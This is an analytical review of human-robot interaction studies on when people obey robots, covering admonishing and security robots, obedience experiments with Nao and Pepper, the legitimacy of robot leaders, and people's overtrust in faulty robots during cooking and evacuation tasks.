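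To learn how a professional approaches people who break rules, Mizumaru and colleagues hired a security guard with nine and a half years' experience. Twelve people walked past him in a shopping mall, pretending either to smoke or to be lost. The guard walked faster toward the smokers, averaging 1.31 metres per second compared with 1.13 toward people who pretended to be lost. In 17 of 24 approaches to smokers, he also turned sharply just before reaching them and cut in front of them, which he never did with the others. If a smoker kept walking, he walked ahead of them to stay in sight. When the researchers asked him about the difference, he said he had not been aware of it.

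They then programmed a humanoid robot, on a wheeled base that can move in any direction, to do the same. The robot predicts where a pedestrian will be at a future time t by assuming that they keep their present velocity v:

P(t) = P(now) + v × (t − now).

Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second will be 3.6 metres further along in three seconds. The software tries meeting times up to ten seconds ahead, in steps of 0.01 seconds, and picks the best route, including the sharp turn at the end.

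In the field experiment, the robot approached people who were using a smartphone while walking. *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019) reports that significantly more of them yielded to the guard-like approach than to a friendly one. This is good evidence about behaviour, since the experiment observed pedestrians who were actually using their phones, but weaker evidence that they accepted the robot's authority. A robot that cuts in front of people absorbed in their phones may simply be easier to notice, and some people may have stopped to avoid a collision. Recording whether each person had looked at the robot would help separate these explanations.

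Noticing a robot is often not enough to make people comply, as the smoker showed. In *Stop Ignoring Me!*, Schneider, Kanda and colleagues had a robot ask 160 people using phones in a shopping mall to stop, and about half ignored it. Interviews with 19 people suggested that those who ignored the robot tended to tell themselves the matter was unimportant, which spared them the discomfort of knowingly doing something wrong. The researchers then changed the robot's approach to anticipate this excuse. When they tried it on 167 more people, significantly fewer ignored the robot. They tested the two versions one after the other rather than in random order, so differences between the crowds could account for part of the improvement.

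A four-legged robot got a similar result on a university campus and in a park during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020) reports that about half the people the robot asked to keep their distance did so. Most of the others glanced at it and walked away, and some said it wasn't friendly enough. The city had no COVID-19 patients at the time, which gave people less reason to listen. The study didn't measure how many groups would have moved apart anyway, so the robot could have persuaded fewer than half.

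None of these robots could punish anyone, but about half of the people in two of the studies still did what a machine asked. This suggests that many people will follow a reasonable rule when reminded of it, but it doesn't show that they would follow a mistaken rule.

### Polite requests and commands

Much of the research on robots that give people commands asks people what they would do, rather than observing what they do. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 61 and 93 people, about a robot that has to clean where someone has put their things. One was set in a train station and the other at home. The experiments compared 15 ways the robot could get the person to make room, including thanking, joking, being annoying, commanding and threatening.

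Friendly and neutral approaches were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Threats and commands led to reactance and fear. In the train station, people found a request more acceptable if they trusted the robot and thought it was polite, but their compliance depended on how much power they felt it had over them. A robot could therefore gain compliance by seeming more powerful, without becoming more acceptable.

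Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied how power and politeness affect whether people let a robot go first. Their 335 online participants watched videos that put them in the place of someone in a hurry, carrying heavy shopping and waiting for a lift with room for only one. A robot delivering food then arrived. Participants had read either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it was dominant and would not always do so. They first chose whether to let a silent robot go ahead. In a second trial, the robot asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!", and added that the food was getting cold. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

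The table shows how many people said they would let the robot go first. The ranges cover separate groups that read the same description.

| What people had read about the robot | No request | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives way to humans | 34–38% | 62–68% | 50–56% |
| It is dominant | 40–48% | 83% | 65% |

Asking seems to help a great deal, but the request always came in the second trial and always included a reason. Some of the increase could be due to the reason, or to having already been through the situation once.

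Politeness probably made the robot more effective, although Babel and colleagues conclude that it only made the robot more acceptable. They compared the polite request with the command in three separate pairs of groups and found no significant difference in any pair, but the polite request did better in all three. Averaged over the pairs, 71% would yield to the request and 57% to the command. With roughly 170 people in total for each wording, chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

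The robot was most successful at getting people to let it enter the lift first when they believed it was dominant and it asked politely. They may have thought it would probably go first anyway, in which case its power influenced them as much as its politeness. After participants had chosen, some who expected the robot to wait saw it enter first. Those who had meant to go first reported about twice as much reactance as those who had agreed to let the robot go first.

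Babel and colleagues suggest that people may need to start seeing service robots as equals. That would get the food delivered sooner, but it isn't obvious that a hot meal should take priority over a person with heavy bags. The researchers also worry about assertive robots delaying people who can't stand for long. They asked participants how they would treat a human courier who behaved the same way. In three of the six groups, significantly more people said they would give way to the human, by about 20 percentage points. But participants had watched the robot on video and only imagined the courier.

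### Rebukes for improper requests

A robot can also defend a norm by objecting to what someone asks of it. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) had 31 people act out a scene with a talking robot that was helping two teammates, Sam and Riley, build a circuit. Each participant played Riley and made scripted, improper requests while Sam was out of the room. They asked the robot for the code Sam needed to collect payment, asked it to take five minutes off the team's time, invited it to call Sam unqualified, and asked it to play a prank on Sam. The robot could reply in four ways.

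In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the study online with 200 people, who watched short videos of the scene. The ratings below come from this online study and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style of rebuke | What the robot said | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong", and that the request was unacceptable | 5.17 | 5.76 |
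| Formal | An apology, and a reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar | A passive-aggressive remark beginning "Hey friend" | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants in both studies favoured the direct replies, whether blunt or formal, over the indirect ones. One online participant pointed out that the vague reply didn't tell Riley whether the answer was yes or no. People also thought the replies to the request for Sam's payment code were, on average, too polite for such a serious matter.

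In this table, "effective" means that onlookers guessed a response would work. No participant was trying to steal a payment code, and even those who faced the real robot were reading out requests they hadn't chosen to make. Someone caught cheating might take a blunt rebuke much worse than a spectator does. These studies are therefore a guide to what people think a robot should say, unlike the shopping-mall experiments, which observed how people acted when a robot said it to them.

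The online participants also raised the question of what the robot could do to Riley next, which the ratings don't cover. The robot already kept the score and gave out the payment codes. Several people wanted to know whether it had a manager's authority or could punish its teammates, and about 20 raised concerns about the data it collected, including who would see it. These concerns are reasonable, because the same polite reminder is much closer to a threat if the robot sends a report to the boss.

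### Security robots

The public doesn't always welcome security robots, whose job is enforcement. Marcu, Lin and colleagues recount in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* that the New York Police Department cancelled its contract for Digidog, a robotic dog, after a public backlash.

Several studies examine what would make such robots more acceptable. *Autonomy Acceptance Model (AAM)* (Ye, Jo and colleagues, 2024) used an online experiment to examine the roles of autonomy and risk. *Security Robot Power and Acceptance* (Ye and Robert, 2025) applies French and Raven's five bases of power to security robots. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) focuses on reward power, examining how a robot's ability to offer rewards affects acceptance and trust.

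People who approve of a security robot in general can still ignore it, for example when they are late for a train. If rewards won their approval, that approval is also not evidence that the robot stops the right people.

Fairness bears more directly on whether the robot is right. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines two kinds. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, for instance whether a robot at an office entrance stops everyone without a badge or only some of them. Interactional fairness concerns how the robot treats the people it stops, such as whether it is courteous and explains itself. A robot can be courteous to someone it should not have stopped, and the courtesy may make that person slower to object. A polite robot combined with an easy way to complain might be best for catching the robot's errors.

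There is less evidence on how people behave toward security robots. Jois and Wagner describe a 2018 field study in which Agrawal and Williams observed a robot guard in a public place and found that people complied less when it behaved very aggressively. This need not conflict with Mizumaru's result, since walking briskly and cutting in front of someone is fairly mild assertiveness. However, McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, cites work in which people complied more with coercive language than with an offer of a reward, the opposite of what Saunderson and Nejat found with Pepper's penalties.

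McClurg's own experiment, carried out with Wagner, tested a robot that doesn't need compliance. In virtual reality, 150 men played the part of a school shooter for five minutes. For most of them, a robot on each floor tried to get in the way. When the robots raced to where the shooter was heading and used sirens, flashing lights and smoke, there were 46.6% fewer victims than with no robot. Adding only the siren and lights to a robot that was already in the way made no significant difference, while adding smoke did, which suggests that blocking the shooter's view worked better than signalling alarm.

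A robot that blocks people or locks their arms can stop someone who would never accept its authority, but people also lose the chance to refuse when it is wrong. McClurg's design relies on security cameras to locate the shooter, and if they mistakenly identified a fleeing student, the robot would get in that student's way.

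## When people accept a robot's authority

A robot that can't restrain people or block their way depends on their willingness to obey it. Putting such a robot in charge makes people follow it more in some experiments and less in others. In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to legitimacy, arguing that the title of leader does little by itself and that people follow a robot leader when they accept its power as proper. This explanation is easier to judge alongside older obedience experiments, in which researchers simply put a robot in charge and observed who refused.

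### Renaming files for 80 minutes

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people at the University of Manitoba rename computer files by hand, from .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. The files came in sets of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many sets there would be. The researchers said they needed the data for machine-learning software. They told participants three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked.

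Half the participants had a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat as their experimenter. The other half had Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot with a child-like voice, controlled by a hidden operator in the next room. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter responded with increasingly firm prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." Participants who kept insisting could leave. If someone resumed work and later tried to quit again, the experimenter started over with the mildest prod. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of people obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot.

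People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had kept renaming files even though they thought the robot might be broken. Renaming more files did no harm to anyone, however.

The gap of 40 percentage points can't be attributed solely to Nao being a machine. The man in a lab coat was also bigger, had an adult voice and answered at once, while Nao needed "thinking time" so that its operator could react. It is also unclear whether the title of experimenter gave the robot any influence, because nobody received the same prods from a robot without the title or from a message on the screen, and some of the 46% might have stayed for any reminder.

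Later experiments from the same laboratory make this more plausible. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the humanoid with other machines. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of people working to the end, and a box resembling a computer server kept 50%. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body on obedience, but one round of these experiments had only 32 people, so they could have missed a fairly large effect. If a talking server does about as well as a humanoid, much of the authority probably comes from the setting, a university laboratory asking for data. The original paper, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, similarly suggests that participants may shift the authority from the robot to a person.

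A newer experiment in Poland used Pepper, which is about twice as tall as Nao. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, 63% of people obeyed Pepper and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked less under the robot, renaming 224 files on average, compared with 355 under the human. The average time per file rose from 23 seconds to 82, a much bigger change than the drop in the number of files. A few people who almost stopped working probably account for much of the increase. They resisted without quitting, so the obedience rate would not reflect their resistance.

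### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

The prods in Manitoba came from the best-known experiments on obedience, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the 1960s. An experimenter told people to give a man in another room an electric shock each time he got a question wrong. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but many people continued to voltages they thought were dangerous.

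In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński ran a milder version in which 20 people took instructions from a professor and 20 from a robot. In each group, 90% pressed every button they were told to. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction, but a gap as large as the one in Manitoba is unlikely.

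It seems strange that people would obey a robot more when it asks them to hurt someone than when it asks them to rename files. One reason may be that pressing ten buttons is much quicker than 80 minutes of clerical work. Participants may also have suspected the shocks were fake, a long-standing problem with this design, and so had little reason to refuse either experimenter.

Embarrassment is a third possible explanation, though it fits the results less well. Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming rude if they refused the experimenter face to face. In versions of the experiment where stopping required a confrontation, about 55% of people on average continued to the end, compared with about 11% where it didn't. People presumably worry less about offending a machine, so they should obey a robot less than a professor. They did when the task involved files, but not when it involved shocks.

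Ethical rules limit what such experiments can test. According to Science in Poland, researchers may now repeat Milgram's procedure only if the supposed shocks stop at 150 volts (ten buttons) and they look after participants' mental state afterwards. This limit spares participants the worst distress, but it also removes the voltages at which they would have most reason to refuse. Renaming files is a gentler way to study obedience, and Cormier's group proposed guidelines for this kind of research. But prodding participants to continue still conflicts with their right to leave when they want to, a basic protection in research. Because the task is harmless, it also can't show whether people would do something harmful on a robot's orders.

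### Human-likeness and physical presence

Nao looks like a toy, so a more imposing robot might get more obedience. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a coach's appearance and physical presence matter. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, a skill that takes several hundred images to master. When they asked to stop, the coach repeatedly urged them to continue.

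The coach was a human researcher, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). On a 100-point scale of human-likeness, Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Half the participants had the coach beside them, and the other half saw the coach over live video. All three coaches kept to a script and ignored any question it didn't cover, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in Manitoba.

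Civilians still practised much longer with the human coach, averaging 21.5 minutes compared with less than ten with the robots. In a second study, military cadets, who are used to a strict chain of command, continued for about 28 minutes with a human and about 8 to 11 with a robot. The robot's human-likeness and physical presence had only weak effects in both studies.

The first study's analysis included 60 people, ten for each combination of coach and presence, so it could have detected only large effects. Haring and colleagues also excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour. People who keep practising whenever a coach asks are the most likely to run out of time, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most obedient participants.

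The effect of a robot's appearance may depend on what the robot asks for. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of two robots making requests. One was TIAGo, which has a roughly human upper body, and the other was a Turtlebot, a box on wheels. The table shows how many people said they would comply.

| Request | TIAGo | Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
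| Follow the robot during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug a faulty cleaning robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

Some participants thought TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, which is reassuring in a fire. Others found the Turtlebot cute and harmless, which may have helped when it asked for their ID. The sample was small, so the differences between the robots may not be reliable. The differences between the requests are much larger, and suggest that people care more about what a robot asks for than how it looks.

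Research on AI without a robot body also gives little support to the idea that people obey machines more when they seem human. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people preferred human-sounding AI agents but more often went along with robotic-sounding ones. In one, people answered trivia questions and then saw the AI's response. They may expect a robotic-sounding agent to be better at facts. If so, the effect might not extend to a robot giving orders.

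### Giving a robot power over a team

The file, shock and radar experiments all compared a robot in charge with a human in charge. To measure the effect of putting a robot in charge, researchers have to compare the same robot with and without that role. Saunderson and Nejat did this with a Pepper robot, which persuaded people less when it was in charge.

Authority made the robot less influential in the Toronto experiment, but Hou, Lee and Jung found the opposite. In their experiment, as McClurg summarises it, each participant worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced the participant significantly more. The human and the robot were competing for influence over the same person.

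Cao and colleagues tried to explain such conflicts in three experiments with 431 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick the analysis with the most interesting result. The experiments were online, mostly with a virtual robot. Participants decided how to allocate something when the best answer was uncertain, and they answered on a continuous scale, which can record partial as well as full agreement.

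Power in these experiments meant control of resources. The leader made the final decisions and controlled bonuses, so participants had a financial reason to cooperate with it, whether or not they thought it had a right to lead.

In the first two experiments, the researchers gave power to either the robot or the human. They told participants that this arrangement was legitimate, told them it was illegitimate, or gave no explanation. The two justifications they used were competence (whoever is better at the task should lead) and procedural fairness (the leader got the position through a fair process). People complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power was illegitimate.

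The best evidence that legitimacy matters comes from changing the justification for a robot's leadership while keeping its title and powers the same. When the justification is competence, people may follow the robot for its expertise without caring whether it has a right to command. Fairness is a better test of legitimacy because a robot chosen as leader by a fair draw is no better at the task than one chosen through favouritism. Extra compliance with the fairly chosen robot is therefore harder to explain as deference to expertise.

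The bonuses make it harder to tell whether legitimacy itself mattered. Someone who hears that a robot got its job unfairly may also expect it to hand out bonuses unfairly, and so see little point in pleasing it. Repeating the experiment with fixed pay would show whether legitimacy still mattered without bonuses.

### Legitimacy as the link

In their third experiment, Cao and colleagues used a more realistic collaboration and offered no ready-made justification, to test whether people would judge a robot leader and a human leader differently on their own. Participants saw the robot leader as less legitimate, which accounted for their lower compliance with it.

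The method behind that last claim is mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate factor and a part that doesn't:

total effect = (a × b) + c′.

Here *a* is the difference in perceived legitimacy between a robot leader and a human one, *b* is the change in compliance that goes with each extra point of legitimacy, and *c′* is the effect on compliance of everything else about having a robot as leader. In an invented example, people rate the robot 0.8 points less legitimate, and each extra point of legitimacy goes with moving ten percentage points further toward the leader's proposal. The robot's lower legitimacy then reduces compliance by eight percentage points. If compliance is ten percentage points lower in total, the other two come from something else, such as an irritating voice.

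The weak part of such an analysis is *b*, because researchers can randomly assign people to a robot leader but not to a level of perceived legitimacy. A participant who thinks the robot is clever may for that reason both accept its leadership and adopt its proposals, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the effect of perceived cleverness to legitimacy. The first two experiments help with this problem because they changed legitimacy directly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this change was fairly weak, which may be why it affected compliance more clearly than some of people's attitudes. A stronger change, such as letting participants watch the selection take place, might have a larger effect.

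Even then, the results would apply most directly to teams that work through a screen and have one clear leader. A warehouse robot may have no title, and workers may depend on it only because it brings them the next box. They could follow its pace for years without asking whether it had a right to set that pace.

### Following a pointless rule from ChatGPT

People also follow rules from sources with no obvious right to make them. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested this on screen, without a robot. Each participant saw 20 coins worth ten cents each, and one coin disappeared every second. Pressing a button stopped the loss and let the participant keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Obeying cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Stopping early didn't save time, because participants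 still had to wait out the remaining seconds.

Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Suri and colleagues explain why people might follow it anyway with a framework called CRISP, which treats compliance C as a function of four things:

C = f(R, I, S, P).

R is respect for rules as such, I is the person's own incentive, S is conformity with what others do or expect, and P is concern for others' welfare. In this task, the person has an incentive to break the rule and nobody else's welfare is at stake, so the only reasons to wait are respect for rules and conformity.

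The researchers told some of the 977 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others that a fellow user of the survey site had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so any effect of being told that ChatGPT chose the rule is probably small.

These results are weak evidence that people accept ChatGPT as a legitimate authority. A stranger on a survey site has no authority over other users either. In earlier versions of the coins task, about 58% of people followed the rule when an experimenter set it, which is no more than when the stranger or the chatbot did. Participants also read the rule in the researchers' own instructions, so many may have assumed they were supposed to follow it and paid little attention to where it came from.

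People who felt closer to the rule setter, whether it was the human or ChatGPT, had stronger beliefs about what others did and expected, and were more likely to act on those beliefs. Suri and colleagues measured closeness but did not vary it, so people who respect rules may simply also feel closer to whoever makes them. If closeness is a cause, a company could get employees to follow an AI system's rules by making the system feel familiar, without improving the rules.

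### Who answers for the robot

In the obedience experiments, someone introduced every robot to the participants. A researcher told them that Nao was highly advanced, and the robot had the university's backing. Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, call this extrinsically conferred authority. They cite an android modelled on a famous professor that got people to shred documents, but only if they knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible.

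Weerawardhana and colleagues consider three possible influences on compliance: the robot's look and manner, the assurances it gives, and its "guarantor", the human responsible for it. They also object to using compliance as a measure of trust. Asking people "Did you trust the robot?" after they have followed it invites the answer yes, so the team asked "Why did you comply?" instead.

People had never met the robot before, and as reasons they mostly cited its appearance, things they had seen in the media, the situation, and background stories they had invented. Some would have handed over their ID because they assumed that the robot, or the place where they came across it, was trustworthy.

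In an online study, 50 people ranked assurances that a robot might add to its request. Across the fire, ID and cable scenarios, only 8 of the 146 first-place rankings went to a report that a colleague had complied and all had gone well, while 31 went to simply repeating the request. In a fire, people may want an instruction they can act on immediately, and a story about a colleague wastes time.

A colleague who follows a robot shows others that doing so was safe once, whereas a building manager who says "this robot acts for me" gives it some authority to direct people. The manager also gives them someone to blame or complain to if it goes wrong. An employee could accept the robot's authority without knowing whether it works, so vouching can raise compliance without raising trust in the machine. Vouching is only as reliable as the manager's knowledge of the robot, and a manager who is wrong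 about it will lead more people to follow it.

Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot influence without anyone vouching for it. They interviewed 11 researchers about how they hide the operator in Wizard of Oz studies, then programmed Pepper to show signs of a human operator instead. Pepper held open-ended conversations, replied after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds and appeared to know what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment, 942 people watched videos of Pepper with or without such behaviour and decided whether to comply with its requests.

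The new behaviour increased compliance but made people rate the robot as having less authority. In the mediation formula, if authority increases compliance at all, then *a* × *b* was negative and *c′* was positive and larger in magnitude. Something other than authority must have persuaded people to comply. They may have suspected that a person was secretly operating the robot, and people tend to behave more cooperatively when they feel watched. If so, a Wizard of Oz experiment could overestimate how readily people obey machines when participants suspect there is a human operator.

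### Whether legitimacy resolves the conflict

Part of the conflict comes from setting different comparisons side by side.

| What researchers compared | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in charge and human in charge | Renaming files, with Nao | 46% and 86% obeyed to the end |
| | Renaming files, with Pepper | 63% and 75% obeyed |
| | Giving fake shocks | 90% in both groups obeyed fully |
| | Practising with radar images (civilians) | Under 10 minutes and 21.5 minutes |
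| Same robot in charge and not in charge | Memory and attention tasks, with Pepper | Less persuasive in charge |
| | Team decisions (Hou, Lee and Jung) | More influential in charge |
| Robot with legitimate and illegitimate power | Online allocation decisions | More compliance when legitimate |

Hou, Lee and Jung's result conflicts with the one from Toronto. It is consistent with the first four rows, because a robot can gain influence from being in charge and still get less obedience than a human.

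Legitimacy could explain this, since Pepper's participants were uneasy in a way that suggests they doubted its right to run the session. Other research indicates that robots start at a disadvantage. In *Robot in Charge*, Li, Ju and Nass showed people videos of a person and a robot together. Viewers trusted both more when the robot was the less dominant partner, but had no such preference when both partners were human. Some roles seem to suit robots better than others. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that children were willing to let a teacher robot act independently but expected a robot they were mentoring to defer to them.

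This explanation can fit almost any result afterwards, because we can infer whether people found a robot leader legitimate from whether they followed it. Cao and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning by varying legitimacy in two experiments and measuring it separately in the third. Researchers can no longer do either for the people who met Pepper in Toronto.

The scope of the robot's authority may explain as much, since people may accept its authority over some matters and not others. An experimenter has a recognised right to run a session, which includes asking people to sit down and carry on, but not to decide how many police stations someone remembers. Everyone in the Toronto study finished the session that Pepper ran, even though they were less willing to adopt its answers, and nearly half of Nao's participants kept renaming files. In Cao's experiments, by contrast, the leader's role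 included making the final decision, so deferring to it on that decision was part of the job. Whether authority raises compliance may therefore depend on whether the request falls within the robot's role.

Other findings don't fit the legitimacy account well. People followed a costly rule just as often when it came from a chatbot as when it came from a stranger, and they complied more with Chang's robot as they saw it as having less authority. Habit, politeness and the feeling of being watched probably matter too. The evidence supports legitimacy as one cause of compliance with robot leaders, but not as the explanation for all the conflicting results.

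A direct test of legitimacy would put Pepper in charge of all the participants. Half would learn that it had won the position in a fair draw, and half that someone had given it the job as a favour. Before starting, they would all rate how proper its authority was. Pay would stay fixed, and half of Pepper's suggestions would be wrong. If legitimacy matters in the way Cao and colleagues propose, people should follow the fairly chosen robot more often. They would probably also follow more of its wrong suggestions, because winning a fair draw wouldn't make Pepper's suggestions more accurate.

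## Following a robot that is wrong

Few of the experiments on robot leaders gave people a clear mistake to catch. In their mock kitchen, Karli and colleagues built one into every recipe, either mushroom in place of sausage or zucchini in place of spinach. Cooks chopped the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot in 9 of 30 trials when the robot acted as their supervisor, and in none of 35 when it acted as their subordinate.

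### The nine cases in the kitchen

The supervisor robot read out each step and brought ingredients unprompted, while the subordinate robot waited until the cook asked for an ingredient by name. Every cook made two dishes, and in both the robot made a mistake and then passed the right ingredient. In the second dish, three seconds after the mistake, it also said "Oops. I think I made a mistake", then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes has trouble with foods of the same colour.

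Four of the nine cooks who used a wrong ingredient had not noticed the error. One of them thought zucchini and spinach looked alike, and another wasn't "thinking about it too much". The other five said aloud that the ingredient was wrong, or might be, and used it anyway.

Each of the nine cases involved a different person. The analysis included 15 people with a supervisor robot, so 60% of them used a wrong ingredient at some point, a larger share than the figure of 9 in 30 suggests. Eight of the nine cases happened in the first dish.

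As in Jois and Wagner's exoskeleton study, the original analysis treats each person's two trials as independent. On the first dish alone, which avoids this problem, 8 of 15 people followed the supervisor's mistake and none of 17 followed the subordinate's. Chance alone would produce a split this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The exclusions are more worrying. Karli and colleagues left out five people who had misread the robot's role, all of whom had worked with the supervisor. People who don't see a robot as their boss may be the most willing to ignore it. The researchers also left out one person who never reported any mistake by the robot. Judging by the group sizes, this person worked with the subordinate, and may well have cooked whatever it delivered.

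If the five would all have refused the wrong ingredient and the sixth person used it, the counts for the first dish would be 8 of 20 for the supervisor and 1 of 18 for the subordinate, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The exclusions probably exaggerated the effect but are unlikely to have created it.

The supervisor robot seemed more expert as well as more senior, so it is harder to say which part of its role mattered. Cooks with the subordinate robot had also just named the ingredient themselves, so they were likely to notice a wrong one, such as a mushroom instead of sausage. Researchers could test how much of the difference came from naming the ingredient by having the supervisor robot make cooks read each name aloud. This might help the four cooks who missed the error, but probably not the other five, who had already seen it.

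Those five had no penalty to fear, so the experiment shows deference without coercion. But the stove was make-believe, and they may have seen no reason to argue over a mushroom that nobody was going to eat.

### Smoke in the corridor

People have more reason to care whether a robot is right when there is a fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people one at a time to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment properly, but with the others it went into the wrong room and circled twice.

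Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When people opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs.

Only 13 of them had seen it navigate badly, and a group that small might include no one who refused even if as many as a quarter of people would. The researchers also tried more extreme versions on another 16 people. In one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an experimenter told several people that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside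 it and 3 left by the marked exit.

In the main experiment, the robot made its mistakes before the alarm, although the study is often cited as a case of people following a wrong robot. During the alarm it pointed to a different exit, and nothing in the corridor showed that this exit was unsafe. A robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room could still have known where an exit was. The dark room is a much better test of whether people follow a wrong instruction, but it had few participants. Only the robot's obvious errors during the emergency led people to question its directions.

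In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner (2018), who worked on the experiment, discusses what participants said afterwards. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Many had missed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Some saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in danger, or assumed it was part of the study. When the researchers asked participants whether following the robot meant they trusted it, 81% said yes. Weerawardhana and colleagues object to this kind of leading question.

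Earlier experiments on a screen had found the opposite. People moved through a virtual maze and chose at the start of each round whether to use a guide robot. One round of bad guidance cut the number who chose the robot by 50% when the task was to escape an emergency within 30 seconds, and by 30% when it was to earn a bonus of up to $1. People in the bonus version said they had lost trust in the robot, but many kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

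The on-screen maze and the corridor experiment differed in many ways, including the surprise and smoke in the corridor. It seems important that the maze software had people choose whether to use the robot's help, while the robot in the corridor just pointed. Wagner thinks some people in the corridor may not have realised they had a choice.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a near-replication. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during what seemed to be an ordinary robot study with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a more distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed it. This strengthens the evidence that people follow robots in a fire alarm. It is weaker evidence that people overlook a robot's earlier failures, because the experiment compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, not reliable robots with unreliable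 ones.

### Orange juice and unopened letters

People also overlooked failures when there was no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot met them instead. It worked properly for some of them, but for the rest it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

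The robot then made four odd requests. It asked people to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but there was no clear difference in how often they did what it asked.

The University of Hertfordshire press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. No whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage, but 143 of 160 requests does, at four requests per person, so participants probably refused 17 requests in total.

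People cared at least somewhat about what they were doing. Their compliance differed significantly between actions that could be undone, such as opening a laptop, and actions that couldn't, such as pouring juice into a plant.

In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same team sorted people's explanations. Of the 40, 26 described being on a kind of autopilot, 8 mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave like this, and 6 expressed regret. Some gave more than one kind of answer. The autopilot group combines people who didn't notice anything odd with at least one who "thought it was odd but did not question the decision".

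The requests are also less clearly wrong than the mushroom case. The request about the juice is harder to justify than the others, but a robot that knows its owner's password might well have permission to share it, and some people throw away their letters unopened.

### A robot that contradicts a memory

People can't always tell whether a robot is wrong. For *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video of a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, that managed a family's health care. The video put viewers in the place of someone who remembered their medication time as 5 pm, but the robot told them to take it at 4 pm. When asked what they would do, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time and ten chose neither.

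Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency toward overtrust. But the story doesn't establish which time was correct, and viewers could consult only a fictional person's memory, not their own. Without knowing how accurate the robot was, nobody can tell whether following it was over-reliance.

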